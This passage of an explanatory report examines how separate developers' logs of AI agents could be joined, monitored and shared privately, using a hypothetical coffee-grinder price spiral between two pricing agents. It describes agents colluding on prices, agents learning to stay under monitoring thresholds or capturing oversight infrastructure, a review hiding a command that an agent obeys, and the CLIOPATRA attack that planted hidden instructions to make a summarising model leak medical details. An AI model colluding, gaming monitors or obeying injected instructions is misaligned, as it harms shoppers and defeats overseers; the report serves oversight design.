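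A wider scope would also achieve little unless developers exchanged information quickly. If A noticed the shared price rises at the end of the eighth week and asked B about them the same day, B would already have deleted roughly the first half of its records under a 30-day storage limit. The deleted records would include the first increases, the best evidence of which agent had started the spiral.

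## What would have to be recorded to join the separate logs, and who could join them?

Even if developers A and B had kept all eight weeks of records from the price spiral, they might not have been able to match one set to the other. A's log might list the first seller's agent as "pricing-bot", with no record of who was responsible for it. B's log might use a different clock and include prices but not delivery. Investigators can work around some of these problems later, but they can't recover an identifier that nobody recorded.

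Reid and colleagues propose a "federated audit infrastructure" for shared environments such as marketplaces. Each organisation would keep its own segment of the log, and a shared identity system would link the segments. Each participant would sign its records so that others could detect later changes.

### One purchase in three logs

Suppose the shopper's agent asks both sellers' agents for a quote on the coffee grinder. The first seller's agent raises its listed price from $89 to $95 and quotes $95. The second seller's agent looks at the new listing, raises its own price from $89 to $95 and also quotes $95. The shopper's agent buys from the first seller. Developers A, B and C each have a log of one agent, and the table shows what they could record so that somebody could join the three logs.

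| Field | A's record | B's record | C's record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and owner | Agent 17, first seller | Agent 42, second seller | Agent 88, the shopper | Who is responsible? |
| Transaction number | 900 | 900 | 900 | Do these records belong together? |
| Time, on one clock | 14:02:10 | 14:02:40 | 14:03:00 | What happened first? |
| Event | Raised price from $89 to $95 | Raised price from $89 to $95 | Bought from the first seller for $95 | What did the agent do? |
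| Read beforehand | Second seller's price, $89 | First seller's price, $95 | Both quotes, $95 | What could have influenced it? |
| Signature | Developer A's | Developer B's | Developer C's | Has anyone changed the record? |

Without the owner's name, investigators can't tell whether agents 17 and 42 belong to rival shops or to one person who runs both. An owner identified only by an agent number can also escape a complaint by registering a new agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose a central directory that would tie each agent's identifier to its owner's verified legal identity before the agent could enter a market. This would also apply to agents that other agents create. Srinivasan instead wants a standard that makes each agent traceable to its developer. Joining logs requires both names, because the owner is responsible for the agent and investigators need to know which developer to ask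 for records.

The shopper's agent creates the transaction number and sends it with its request. Every other agent copies the number into its own records and passes it on. Without the number, investigators would have to match records by product, price and time, and a popular grinder may sell several times a minute at the same price. If a helper agent in the middle of a chain drops the number, investigators lose the link to everything that happens afterwards.

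But most of the price changes in the spiral would have happened when no shopper was asking for a quote. The sellers' agents don't exchange messages, so they have no transaction to number. The marketplace would have to number each price change, and each agent would have to record the numbers of the changes it read. Srinivasan's proposed logging rule wouldn't cover these interactions either. It would require a record whenever one agent hands work to another, including the instructions, the output and the developer, but an agent that reads a rival's public listing receives no work from it.

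Clocks that disagree can reverse the apparent order of events. If B's clock runs 45 seconds slow, B's log records the second seller's quote at 14:01:55, and the second seller seems to have raised its price first. In C's log, the shopper's agent sent its request at 14:02:00 and received B's answer at 14:02:41, so B's clock must be between 5 and 46 seconds behind C's. That range is too wide to establish which seller raised its price first. The marketplace could establish the order by timing both changes on its own clock.

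A record of what each agent read also helps. The second seller's agent had read a price of $95 before it raised its own, so the first seller had already changed its price. The record doesn't prove that the $95 price influenced the second seller's agent, which might have raised its price anyway.

Reid and colleagues describe a more thorough method called taint tracing. Software tags each piece of data with its origin and keeps the tag attached as the data moves from agent to agent. If a product review contained a hidden command, investigators could follow the tags from the agent that obeyed it back to the review.

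Finally, the records need a common format. Suppose A records $95 including delivery, while B records $89 and lists the $6 delivery charge in another field. The shopper would pay either seller the same amount, but a program that compared the two "price" fields would show that only the first seller had raised its price. A marketplace can reject messages that lack the right fields, but the participants also have to agree on what each field means.

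### What a signature proves

To sign a record, B's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with B's matching public key can check that the signature fits both the record and the key. If the marketplace changed the second seller's quote from $95 to $89 in its copy of B's record, the signature would no longer fit.

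B could still rewrite its own record, because it has the key and can sign the new version. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an append-only ledger, where participants can add entries but not change them. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so anyone who deletes or edits an entry breaks the chain. B could rebuild the chain from that point on, but if it had already deposited the latest hash with the marketplace, the rebuilt chain wouldn't match that hash.

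None of this guarantees that the record is true. If the second seller's agent quoted $95 and B signed a record of $89, the signature would still be valid. Reid and colleagues explain that a signature shows a participant committed to a record's accuracy, not that the action happened. B might also have left out an event before signing, or someone might have stolen B's key and signed with it.

Investigators can catch some false records by comparing them with the other side's. C's log contains the quote the shopper's agent received, so if B signed $89 and C signed $95, at least one record is wrong. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents issue an acknowledgement of the terms before committing to a deal, which would give investigators two accounts of every purchase.

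But neither C nor A has a copy of the second seller's instructions. If B or the seller falsified them, the other logs wouldn't reveal it. A joint record is therefore better evidence of what the agents sent each other than of why they acted.

### Who would issue identities to agents

According to Reid and colleagues, the standards for digital identifiers and for credentials that others can verify are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. A credential linking agent 42 to the second seller is useful only if the marketplace trusts whoever issued it.

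Reid and colleagues compare this with the web before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. It became almost universal, but no one has the authority and funding to do the same for agents.

Self-hosted agents are the hardest to include. A company that runs agents as a service can issue them identities, but someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine has no company to do this. Commercial operators have little incentive to vouch for agents they don't control. The marketplace could refuse agents without credentials, but an undeclared agent might pose as a human user on the website. Owners with something to hide would be the least likely to register their agents.

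Cancelling an identity is also difficult. A central provider must stay in contact with everyone who might check a credential to reliably tell them it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which suits an agent that shops for an hour better than one that sets prices all year.

Standards bodies have started work on this. Srinivasan describes an initiative that the standards agency NIST announced in February 2026, with a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium is working on identity and on ways for agents to find each other. Agents can already identify themselves to websites through markers such as Web Bot Auth. Wikimedia's investigation would have been easier if OpenAI's agents had used such markers, but they are voluntary, and a website may not check them.

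### Protocols and tracing formats

Two protocols could carry a transaction number between companies. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to one another. Srinivasan includes both in the infrastructure that already lets agents from different developers communicate, but neither combines the participants' logs. Companies may also adopt different standards or implement the same one differently, and Reid and colleagues warn that this could keep agents built with Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's tools from sharing infrastructure.

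It is hard to tell how many transactions between different companies' agents use these protocols. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. That is some evidence of who writes the tools, but it doesn't measure how often different developers' agents use them together. Since few firms were deliberately connecting agents in mid-2026, support for a protocol is a poor measure of its use.

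The best candidate for a common event format is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its operations. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation it belongs to, and the model that answered. These would supply much of the worked record, but several gaps remain:

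- Only the operation and the AI provider are required in every record. Companies record the prompts and the agent's instructions only if they choose to.
- The record for creating an agent has no field for its legal owner.
- The provider field may not name the model's developer. If a seller uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the field should contain Bedrock's name. Many services also accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models, so an investigator may have to rely on the model's name or the server's address.

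The format is also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of several recent versions, one of which renamed the provider field. OpenTelemetry advises makers of older recording tools not to switch to the new version by default, so two sellers' logs could have the same information under different names. There are also separate conventions for Anthropic, OpenAI, and Amazon's and Microsoft's services.

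In June 2026 the project moved all of these conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that they were still marked as "Development" and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. A finished format would make it much easier to compare logs, but companies would still have to agree to share them. Srinivasan argues that the tools are available but a legal requirement to use them is missing.

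### Who could join the records

Several organisations already have records that involve more than one developer's agents.

| Who could join records | What it sees across developers | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Every price and sale on its site | The instructions behind them, and deals made elsewhere |
| Cloud host | Prompts and outputs of the models it serves | Agents that run on other clouds or private machines |
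| Model-routing service, which passes requests to different developers' models | The requests and answers that pass through it | Requests sent straight to a developer |
| Payment network | Completed purchases at many shops | Rejected offers, and the reasons for a price |
| Deployer that uses several developers | The histories of all its own agents | Rivals' instructions and histories |
| Neutral body | Whatever its members send | Non-members' agents, and anything members withhold |
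| Public authority | Incident reports, and records it can legally demand | Most routine activity, and records already deleted |

The marketplace is best placed to notice the price spiral. It has both sellers' prices, timed by the same clock, and it can require sellers to use agent identifiers and a common format. But it may not want to look, because with a 10% commission it would earn $12 on a $120 grinder and $8.90 on an $89 one. It would lose money from the higher price only if enough shoppers stopped buying.

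A cloud host or routing service could sometimes explain the spiral, because it might process the instructions of both sellers' agents. But comparing those instructions would mean examining two rivals' confidential business data, possibly without their permission. A firm that supplied pricing agents to both sellers would be in a similar position.

Payment networks are furthest along in recognising agents. Reid and colleagues report that when an agent makes a purchase through Mastercard's Agent Pay, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all tell that an agent was involved. Visa and Stripe have launched similar systems. The payment record would still exist if the agents left the marketplace to complete the deal. It would show that a shopper's agent had paid $95, but not that the second seller's agent had followed the first seller's price.

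A deployer that uses several developers' models can join its own records today, without anyone's permission. A retailer whose pricing agent runs on A's model and whose purchasing agent runs on B's could check how the two affect each other. This would be an easy place to start, although it wouldn't reveal anything about a competitor's agents.

A neutral body or a public authority could gather records from several companies, but current laws wouldn't require companies to report the price spiral to either one. An overpriced coffee grinder doesn't meet the definition of a reportable incident in the EU or California. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law covers "critical safety incidents", such as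 a loss of control that injures someone.

Whoever joins the records will also need complaints from the public. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some effects are so widely spread that companies may learn of them only from such reports.

One party could notice a pattern and another could explain it. If the marketplace found the 90 intervals in which both sellers raised their prices, it could give the event numbers to a neutral body or an authority, which would ask A and B each for only those 90 records. This would expose far less data than pooling two months of logs, but the marketplace would have to search often enough to find the pattern before A and B deleted the records.

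### Monitoring the whole population of agents

Reid and colleagues would go further and monitor the whole market continuously, as would Tomašev and colleagues. In Reid's version, participants would supply data from monitoring their own agents, and the market operator would combine it and look for bids that reinforce one another and for synchronised price changes. Reid and colleagues argue that the market's rules would have to make these controls mandatory, because sellers profit from successful collusion.

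Tomašev and colleagues propose analysing an interaction graph, in which each agent is a point and each interaction is a line between two points. A cluster of lines might reveal money moving in a circle, or a group of supposed competitors that mostly deal with each other. To reveal the price spiral, the graph would also need a line for each time one agent read another's listing, because the two sellers' agents never exchange a message or a payment.

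A market with 500 sellers has 124,750 pairs to check, so a test that wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand would produce about 125 false alarms each time it ran. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents may interact far too often for human overseers to keep up, and that automated monitoring would have to help.

The graph is mainly meant to reveal whether a group of agents is gaining abilities that none of its members has alone. The methods come from the study of human social networks and would have to be adapted, because people can copy agents, delete them or restart them under new identities. If the second seller replaced its agent every day, the graph could show 30 short-lived agents in a month instead of one that always followed the first seller. This is another reason to tie identifiers to owners.

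Both groups would let the monitoring system trigger circuit breakers, automatic measures that slow or stop trading. In Tomašev and colleagues' plan, the warning signs include a sudden jump in transactions between agents and one group taking an unusual share of resources. The system might start by limiting how often certain agents can act or by raising the cost of their transactions. In a severe case, it would pause all non-essential market activity, and the market would fully reopen only after an analysis of the problem.

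A circuit breaker would help when the ten thousand buying agents all switch shops within minutes, because a short pause gives sellers time to react. It would help much less against a price that climbs for eight weeks. The marketplace could suspend both pricing agents, but it would have to decide when to let them return and how to stop them doing the same again.

Agents could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, which was also a weakness in the laboratory test of fines and suspensions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the measures and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do. Reid and colleagues also want to conceal the triggers for circuit breakers that protect shared resources. But with this secrecy, an honest seller who raised prices because wholesale costs had gone up might not be able to find out why the marketplace had suspended its agent, or how to avoid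 another suspension.

These are mostly proposals, not working systems, and open environments have no operator to run them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed. According to Reid and colleagues, platforms would have to act together to stop a problem that spreads across several of them, and no standards body has brought them together to plan for it. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business by mistake.

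A central system would also give its operator a lot of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or eventually the agents themselves, could capture the infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. Even without a takeover, whoever ran the directory could shut a seller out by cancelling its agent's identifier. Anyone who broke into a central log could learn every seller's pricing strategy. Financial regulators have accepted similar risks in American stock markets, which already have a market-wide audit trail.

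The danger would be smaller if the full logs stayed where they are and the central body received only event numbers, times and hashes. Someone who stole that body's records would then get no prompts or instructions. But the index could still show which businesses deal with each other and how often, unless the companies used cryptographic methods that match records without revealing the rest. Replacing names with code numbers may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes work out whom supposedly anonymous data describes, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

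## Can developers pool usage data without exposing their users?

Two companies can find the entries their logs share without showing each other the rest. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested this kind of matching on real network logs from Canadian institutions, and the matching step took about three minutes for each hour of data. No AI developers appear to have published a test of this or any similar method on each other's usage logs. The main obstacle is probably privacy rather than computing time, because the details that let two developers match their records often also identify their customers.

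### What an agent's log contains

In the coffee grinder example, developer C's log might contain the shopper's address and a remark that the grinder is a present for a sick relative. Developer A's log would include the first seller's costs and lowest acceptable price, and perhaps the password the seller's agent uses to change the listing. If the shopper's agent sent the address to arrange delivery, A has the address too, although the shopper never agreed to A's terms and may not know A exists. A courier whose email the seller's agent reads is in the same position.

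### What the law allows

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. It doesn't cover anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to anonymise logs before sharing them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board put out for consultation in July, contain three tests for this:

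- **No record isolation.** No record has a combination of details that is unique to one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can link a record "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same person's record in another dataset, in the wording of William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, a law firm's summary.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person.

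A joint record of the shopper's purchase would fail the linkage test because its purpose is to connect A's and C's records of the same purchase. The developers would then have to examine whether anyone could single out the shopper, though failing a test doesn't automatically make the data personal.

The price spiral is an easier case. The GDPR protects people, so if both sellers are companies, a record that one of them raised its price from $89 to $95 at 14:02 may contain no personal data. The record might contain personal data if the seller is one person working from home. The sellers could still object that the record exposes their trade secrets, which is partly a question for competition law.

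Deleting names may not be enough when a developer works on a customer's behalf. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. By the same reasoning, if A handles the shopper's address only on the first seller's behalf, the data remain personal for A as long as the seller can identify the shopper. Anonymising data also requires a legal basis. A could normally rely on its original basis if the purpose stayed the same, but comparing logs with a competitor is probably a different purpose from running a seller's agent.

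A developer may also have to tell people about who will receive their data. After a Spanish bank failed, an EU agency collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte couldn't tell from the data alone who had written them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), such data need not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. But the agency had to tell the people who had commented about the transfer, because that duty arose when it collected their comments.

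The European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in November 2025, partly to take account of this ruling. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported that a draft by the Council, which represents the member states, removed the change in February. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the Council's latest draft still left it out.

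American rules depend more on the state and the type of data. Arpaci and colleagues note that California's Consumer Privacy Act, like the GDPR, treats IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) as personal information. They add that such laws make exceptions for cybersecurity only when strictly necessary. Those exceptions wouldn't help with a price spiral. For agents that work for hospitals, the federal health-privacy law HIPAA also tightly restricts sharing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that hospitals may be unable to give their data even to a third party that analyses it for all of them.

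### What contracts add

A developer that has promised a customer zero data retention may have no data from that customer to pool. Business customers also tend to get stricter terms than individuals, and Anthropic excludes all business customers from the usage research described below. The sellers' agents in the grinder example would almost certainly belong to business customers.

Contracts are less useful for protecting data that a developer has already shared. Suppose developer A gives developer B records with codes in place of names, and B promises not to work out whose they are. The European Data Protection Board wouldn't treat that promise as equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties can revise a contract or ignore it. B's promise could support technical safeguards but not replace them.

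### Why anonymous records are hard to match

Suppose the two sellers each raised their price in 100 of the month's 1,000 intervals, and A and B want to know whether the rises coincide in 10 intervals, as chance would predict, or in all 100. If A and B delete the names and times, each has only a total of 100, which fits both answers. If they keep the product and the exact times, they can count the coincidences. But the marketplace's prices are public, so anyone who recorded them could look up which shop raised the price of a grinder at 14:02:10.

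Rounding the times doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A and B exchange only the number of price rises on each day, which averages just over three. Two sellers who always raised prices together would have identical lists for the whole month (3, 5, 2, 4 and so on), and hardly any two shops would have the same 30 numbers by chance, so the daily counts would still reveal the pattern. But because the lists are so distinctive, an outsider could still use public prices to identify the shops.

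Totals for larger groups can also expose individuals. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes the combined salary of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal document shows that the company has six engineers and that five of them form a team costing €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000. A and B would run the same risk if they published totals for overlapping groups of sellers.

### What automated summaries could show

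Anthropic built Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test, Clio categorised nearly 20,000 invented conversations with 94% accuracy.

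Clio can find patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. With a similar system, A could discover that thousands of pricing agents had begun to match their rivals' price rises, and B could look for the same pattern in its own logs. If both found a sharp increase in price matching in the same month, they would have good reason to investigate.

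But these summaries couldn't show whether the first seller's price rises coincided with the second's. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that Clio never analyses the behaviour of a specific individual or customer. Two shops would also be too small a group to appear in the results. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes that companies using AI pool statistics about whole groups of users. This would have the same limitation, since each company's raw events would stay on its own systems. In August 2026 the project was still inviting companies to take part.

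Anthropic has also let outsiders choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each received summaries of about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic found the process slow and resource-intensive. Some badly worded questions also produced misleading categories, which are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. If A asked how each pricing agent was coordinating with its rivals, and didn't allow the answer "it isn't", the summary would report collusion even where there was none.

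### Attempts to identify people from the summaries

Before Anthropic published the pilot's results, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from them. They couldn't identify anyone, though they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a much more successful attack on the researchers' own copy of Clio. They planted conversations that resembled a target's medical conversation and contained hidden instructions. They planted one fewer than the minimum group size, so the group appeared in the results only if the target's conversation joined it. The hidden instructions then made the model include the target's disease in its description of the group. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers extracted the medical history from up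 to 65% of the target conversations, all of which they had invented for the test. When they were confident of an answer, it was almost always right.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical, because the company reveals which weeks a study covered only afterwards and the planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance, and that the Imperial College audit doesn't rule out their attack.

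Anthropic's defence seems reasonable for occasional studies but would be much weaker if developers monitored a market continuously. A rival seller would know about the monitoring and could plant conversations at any time to extract a competitor's costs. Developers would also have to give up random sampling, because it would miss nearly all the matching pairs.

### How much noise would hide the answer

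Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what published statistics reveal. The publisher adds random noise to each number before releasing it, so that any given result would be almost as likely if one event, or all of one customer's events, were missing from the data. A setting called epsilon limits how much the probability can differ. At an epsilon of 0.5, removing the protected data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

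The noise often comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is:

standard deviation = √2 × (most events that the removal could take away) ÷ epsilon

Suppose A and B want to publish how many price rises coincided among a group of sellers, and the true number is either 10 or 100. Readers conclude that it is 100 if the published number is above 55. The table shows how often they would be wrong at an epsilon of 0.5.

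| What the noise protects | Most events removed | Standard deviation | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single event | 1 | 2.8 | Fewer than one in a billion |
| A customer with up to 10 events | 10 | 28 | 5% |
| A customer with up to 50 events | 50 | 141 | 32% |
| A customer with up to 100 events | 100 | 283 | 40% |

Noise that protects a single event leaves the count usable, but it gives little protection to a seller who has raised prices in step with a rival dozens of times. Protecting a customer with up to 50 events raises the noise's standard deviation to about 141, more than the difference between counts of 10 and 100. Readers trying to tell those two counts apart would be wrong almost a third of the time, compared with half the time if they guessed.

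The last row applies to the two grinder sellers, because both take part in every coincidence. Better software can't solve this, because differential privacy for customers prevents anyone from learning what any one customer did, and A and B are trying to learn what two particular customers did.

This method works much better for a whole market. Suppose A and B count the coincidences among 200 separate pairs of sellers, including at most 50 from each pair. The total should be about 2,000 if the sellers act independently and 10,000 if they all move in step. Noise with a standard deviation of 141 would barely affect a difference that large, so A and B could show that pricing agents were generally moving together without revealing which sellers were involved.

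Each new count weakens the protection. If A and B published a count every week for eight weeks, and a customer could contribute 50 events to each one, the epsilons would add up to 4. The permitted factor would rise from 1.65 to about 55.

Differential privacy is much easier to apply to counts than to written descriptions, which is why Tamkin and colleagues didn't use it for Clio. Annamalai and colleagues mention URANIA, another system for summarising conversations, which does offer formal privacy guarantees. Someone also has to calculate the number of coincidences from both logs before anyone can add noise to it.

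### Finding matches without exchanging logs

Private set intersection would let A and B compare their logs without handing them over. Each company turns its log into a list of entries, such as "grinder, 3 May, 14:00 to 14:43, price up". The method finds the entries that appear on both lists and reveals nothing about the others.

In the simplest version from Arpaci and colleagues, A and B share a secret key, which they use to turn each entry into a straight line through zero. A sends one point from each of its lines to a third party that doesn't have the key, and B sends a different point from each of its lines. If two points lie on the same line through zero, they almost certainly came from the same entry. The third party tells A and B which of their points matched, but it can't read the entries. With three companies, each entry becomes a curve that takes three points to identify. Three developers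 could therefore count the price rises that all their sellers shared, which they can't reliably work out by comparing records in pairs.

Arpaci and colleagues tested the method on a week of logs from 54 institutions, looking for IP addresses that had contacted at least three of them in the same hour. An average of 33 institutions took part each hour, and the matching took 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at most. The security programme that supplied the logs still collects them in readable form.

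Price changes are harder to match than IP addresses, because the entries have to be identical. If the first seller raises its price at 14:42 and the second follows at 14:44, the two rises fall in different intervals and the method misses the match. B could enter each rise under the previous interval as well, but this would roughly double the number of chance matches.

B could also cheat by entering all 1,000 intervals, which would reveal all 100 of A's price rises. Arpaci and colleagues assume that participants follow the rules, and acknowledge that even stronger versions of the method remain vulnerable to false entries. Signed event numbers from the marketplace could help if the method checked the signatures.

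Private set intersection would probably be more useful for incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, because account names, like the one that helped connect the two companies' records, can be matched exactly. If both companies had routinely used it to compare lists of outside accounts, they might have made the connection sooner without revealing the accounts that didn't match.

### Counting matches without learning which they are

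If A and B need only the number of coincidences, they can use secure multi-party computation to get it without revealing which intervals matched. A writes 1 for each interval in which its seller raised the price and 0 for the others, and B does the same. Multiplying A's and B's entries for an interval gives 1 only if both prices rose, so the sum of the 1,000 products is the number of coincidences.

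To keep the entries secret, A splits each one into random parts and sends them to two computers run by different organisations. For example, it might split a 1 into 738 and −737. Neither part alone reveals whether the entry was 1 or 0. The computers follow a procedure for multiplying and adding the split numbers, and they combine their parts only for the final total.

Secure multi-party computation can be slow for large calculations. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes a test in which three computers trained a medical model on split data. Training took about 1,200 seconds over a fast network and about 2,700 seconds over one a fifth as fast. In a separate accuracy test, the average error was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary model. Counting the coincidences between two sellers takes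 far less arithmetic than training a model, so computing time shouldn't be a serious obstacle.

But the answer itself can expose a customer. If the total is 100, A learns that B's customer raised its price in the same 100 intervals as A's own customer. Adding enough noise to protect B's customer would also hide the answer.

Splitting the data wouldn't necessarily avoid the GDPR either. An organisation that ran one of the computers on the developers' behalf would be in a similar position to the retailer's agency. Under the draft guidelines, the data would probably count as personal for that organisation if the developers could identify the people concerned.

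### Letting investigators read selected records

None of these calculations can show why the sellers' prices moved together. To find out, someone has to read the agents' instructions and outputs. A and B could copy selected records to a controlled facility, where approved investigators could read them but not take them away. Staff would check any findings before release.

Two existing arrangements resemble this, although neither combined records from different developers. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI's offices. Anthropic's pilot gave researchers less direct access to the data, because Anthropic ran their questions on its own servers.

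A facility would give investigators the best chance of finding the cause, but it would also expose the most data. Someone reading the second seller's instructions might see a shopper's address in the same record. It would therefore make sense to use private set intersection first and bring only the matching records into the facility, since staff could remove shoppers' details from those by hand.

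### Sharing a description of the problem

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by sharing a description of what went wrong and letting each company search its own logs. A report on the price spiral could describe how two pricing agents raised the price of a kitchen product by about a third in eight weeks, each matching the other's increases within minutes. It could name the models and give examples of the kind of instructions that seemed to cause the problem, without identifying any shopper or shop or revealing a password. B could then look for other agents that behaved the same way. Anthropic searched its old logs in this way after the Hugging Face intrusion.

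Even a short report can identify someone if it is too precise. If only one grinder on the marketplace went from $89 to $120 that summer, those two prices would be enough to find both sellers. A report on a break-in may also have to include technical details such as stolen credentials, but the owner can cancel the credentials before anyone shares them.

Reports help only after someone notices a problem, so they work much better for break-ins, which a victim may detect, than for a price that rises by a few dollars a week.

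## Does competition law stop developers from sharing?

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, leaves AI developers fairly free to warn each other about attacks or model flaws. It is more of an obstacle when the shared records include information about prices, customers or business plans, and a joint record of the price spiral would consist mostly of prices. The limits are also unclear enough that companies' lawyers may turn down exchanges that are probably legal. Complaints about this uncertainty led in 2026 to a bill in Congress and a public argument about whether AI companies need an exemption.

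### Agreements between competitors

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but the Supreme Court has long held that this covers only unreasonable restraints. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts use two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide a market, rig bids or limit output are illegal per se, whatever their effect. If a restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

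If developers A and B agreed on what to charge for their models, they would break the law even if prices barely changed. If A told B about a hidden command that makes buying agents leak addresses, a court would look at the effect on competition and probably find no harm. A court may also judge a price agreement by its effect on competition if the agreement is part of a genuine joint project, as Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* argues for joint ventures between chemical companies.

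Safety is a weaker defence to an antitrust claim than one might expect. A society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, such arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

Companies also risk private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If an illegal agreement made 10,000 shoppers each pay $31 too much for a grinder, the shoppers would lose $310,000 in total and could win $930,000.

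### Whose prices would the developers be sharing?

A and B compete to sell AI models, and neither sells coffee grinders. If they exchanged the grinder's listed prices, neither would learn what the other charges for its model. But the two grinder sellers do compete, and A and B could pass confidential information between them. If A gave B the first seller's costs and lowest acceptable price, and B's staff used them to improve the second seller's agent, the first seller's secrets would benefit its competitor even though the sellers had never communicated directly.

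Courts have begun to rule on pricing software that several competitors use. *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two federal appeals court decisions that depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. The claim could proceed if it did, but not if the software used each client's data separately. Mayer Brown sees much legal uncertainty about tools that combine a client's own data with market-wide data.

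By this test, the price spiral may be legal in America, because each seller's agent reads only public listings and nobody has agreed to anything. If A and B investigated it carelessly, they could create more legal risk than the spiral did, because they would be pooling confidential instructions and costs that the agents never exchanged. Competition authorities could demand both sellers' records and still find no violation, which weakens the argument for leaving high prices to them.

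A and B could reduce the risk by comparing only past prices that the marketplace has already published, and by keeping the joint record away from anyone who works on pricing agents. A could also give its half of the record to the Justice Department. That wouldn't be an agreement between competitors, though A's contract with the seller might restrict what it can hand over voluntarily.

EU law also prohibits anticompetitive agreements, but it covers looser forms of coordination as well. Mayer Brown reports that in March 2026 the acting head of the European Commission's competition department said the Commission could pursue algorithmic collusion without proving a formal agreement. Evidence of a concerted practice (informal coordination in place of independent decisions) or an exchange of information can be enough. A and B could therefore be at risk in Europe if they privately exchanged their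 own future prices, even if neither promised to do anything. EU law allows some restrictive agreements if consumers share the benefits, but the companies have to show that the restriction is necessary.

### Which agent records are commercially sensitive?

An analysis on the legal website Mondaq lists price, output, customers, costs and strategic plans as competitively sensitive. It treats discussions of model capabilities, release dates and investment in training as legally riskier than exchanges about particular threats. An agent's log can reveal most of this information, but developers could usually give a safety warning by sharing something less revealing than the log.

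| Record | What a rival developer could learn | What could serve instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly number of requests | Whether customers are leaving, and how well a price cut worked | The share of tested agents that show a fault |
| Customers' names | Whom to approach with a better offer | Codes that reveal only the accounts both developers have |
| Model prices, discounts and running costs | How far it must cut its price to win a customer | Usually nothing, since a warning rarely needs them |
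| An unreleased model's abilities and launch date | Whether to hurry its own launch | A description of the flaw and how to test for it |
| A seller's instructions, costs and lowest price | How that seller competes | The general kind of instruction that causes the problem |
| Accounts and network addresses used in an attack | Little about the business | The record itself, after a privacy check |

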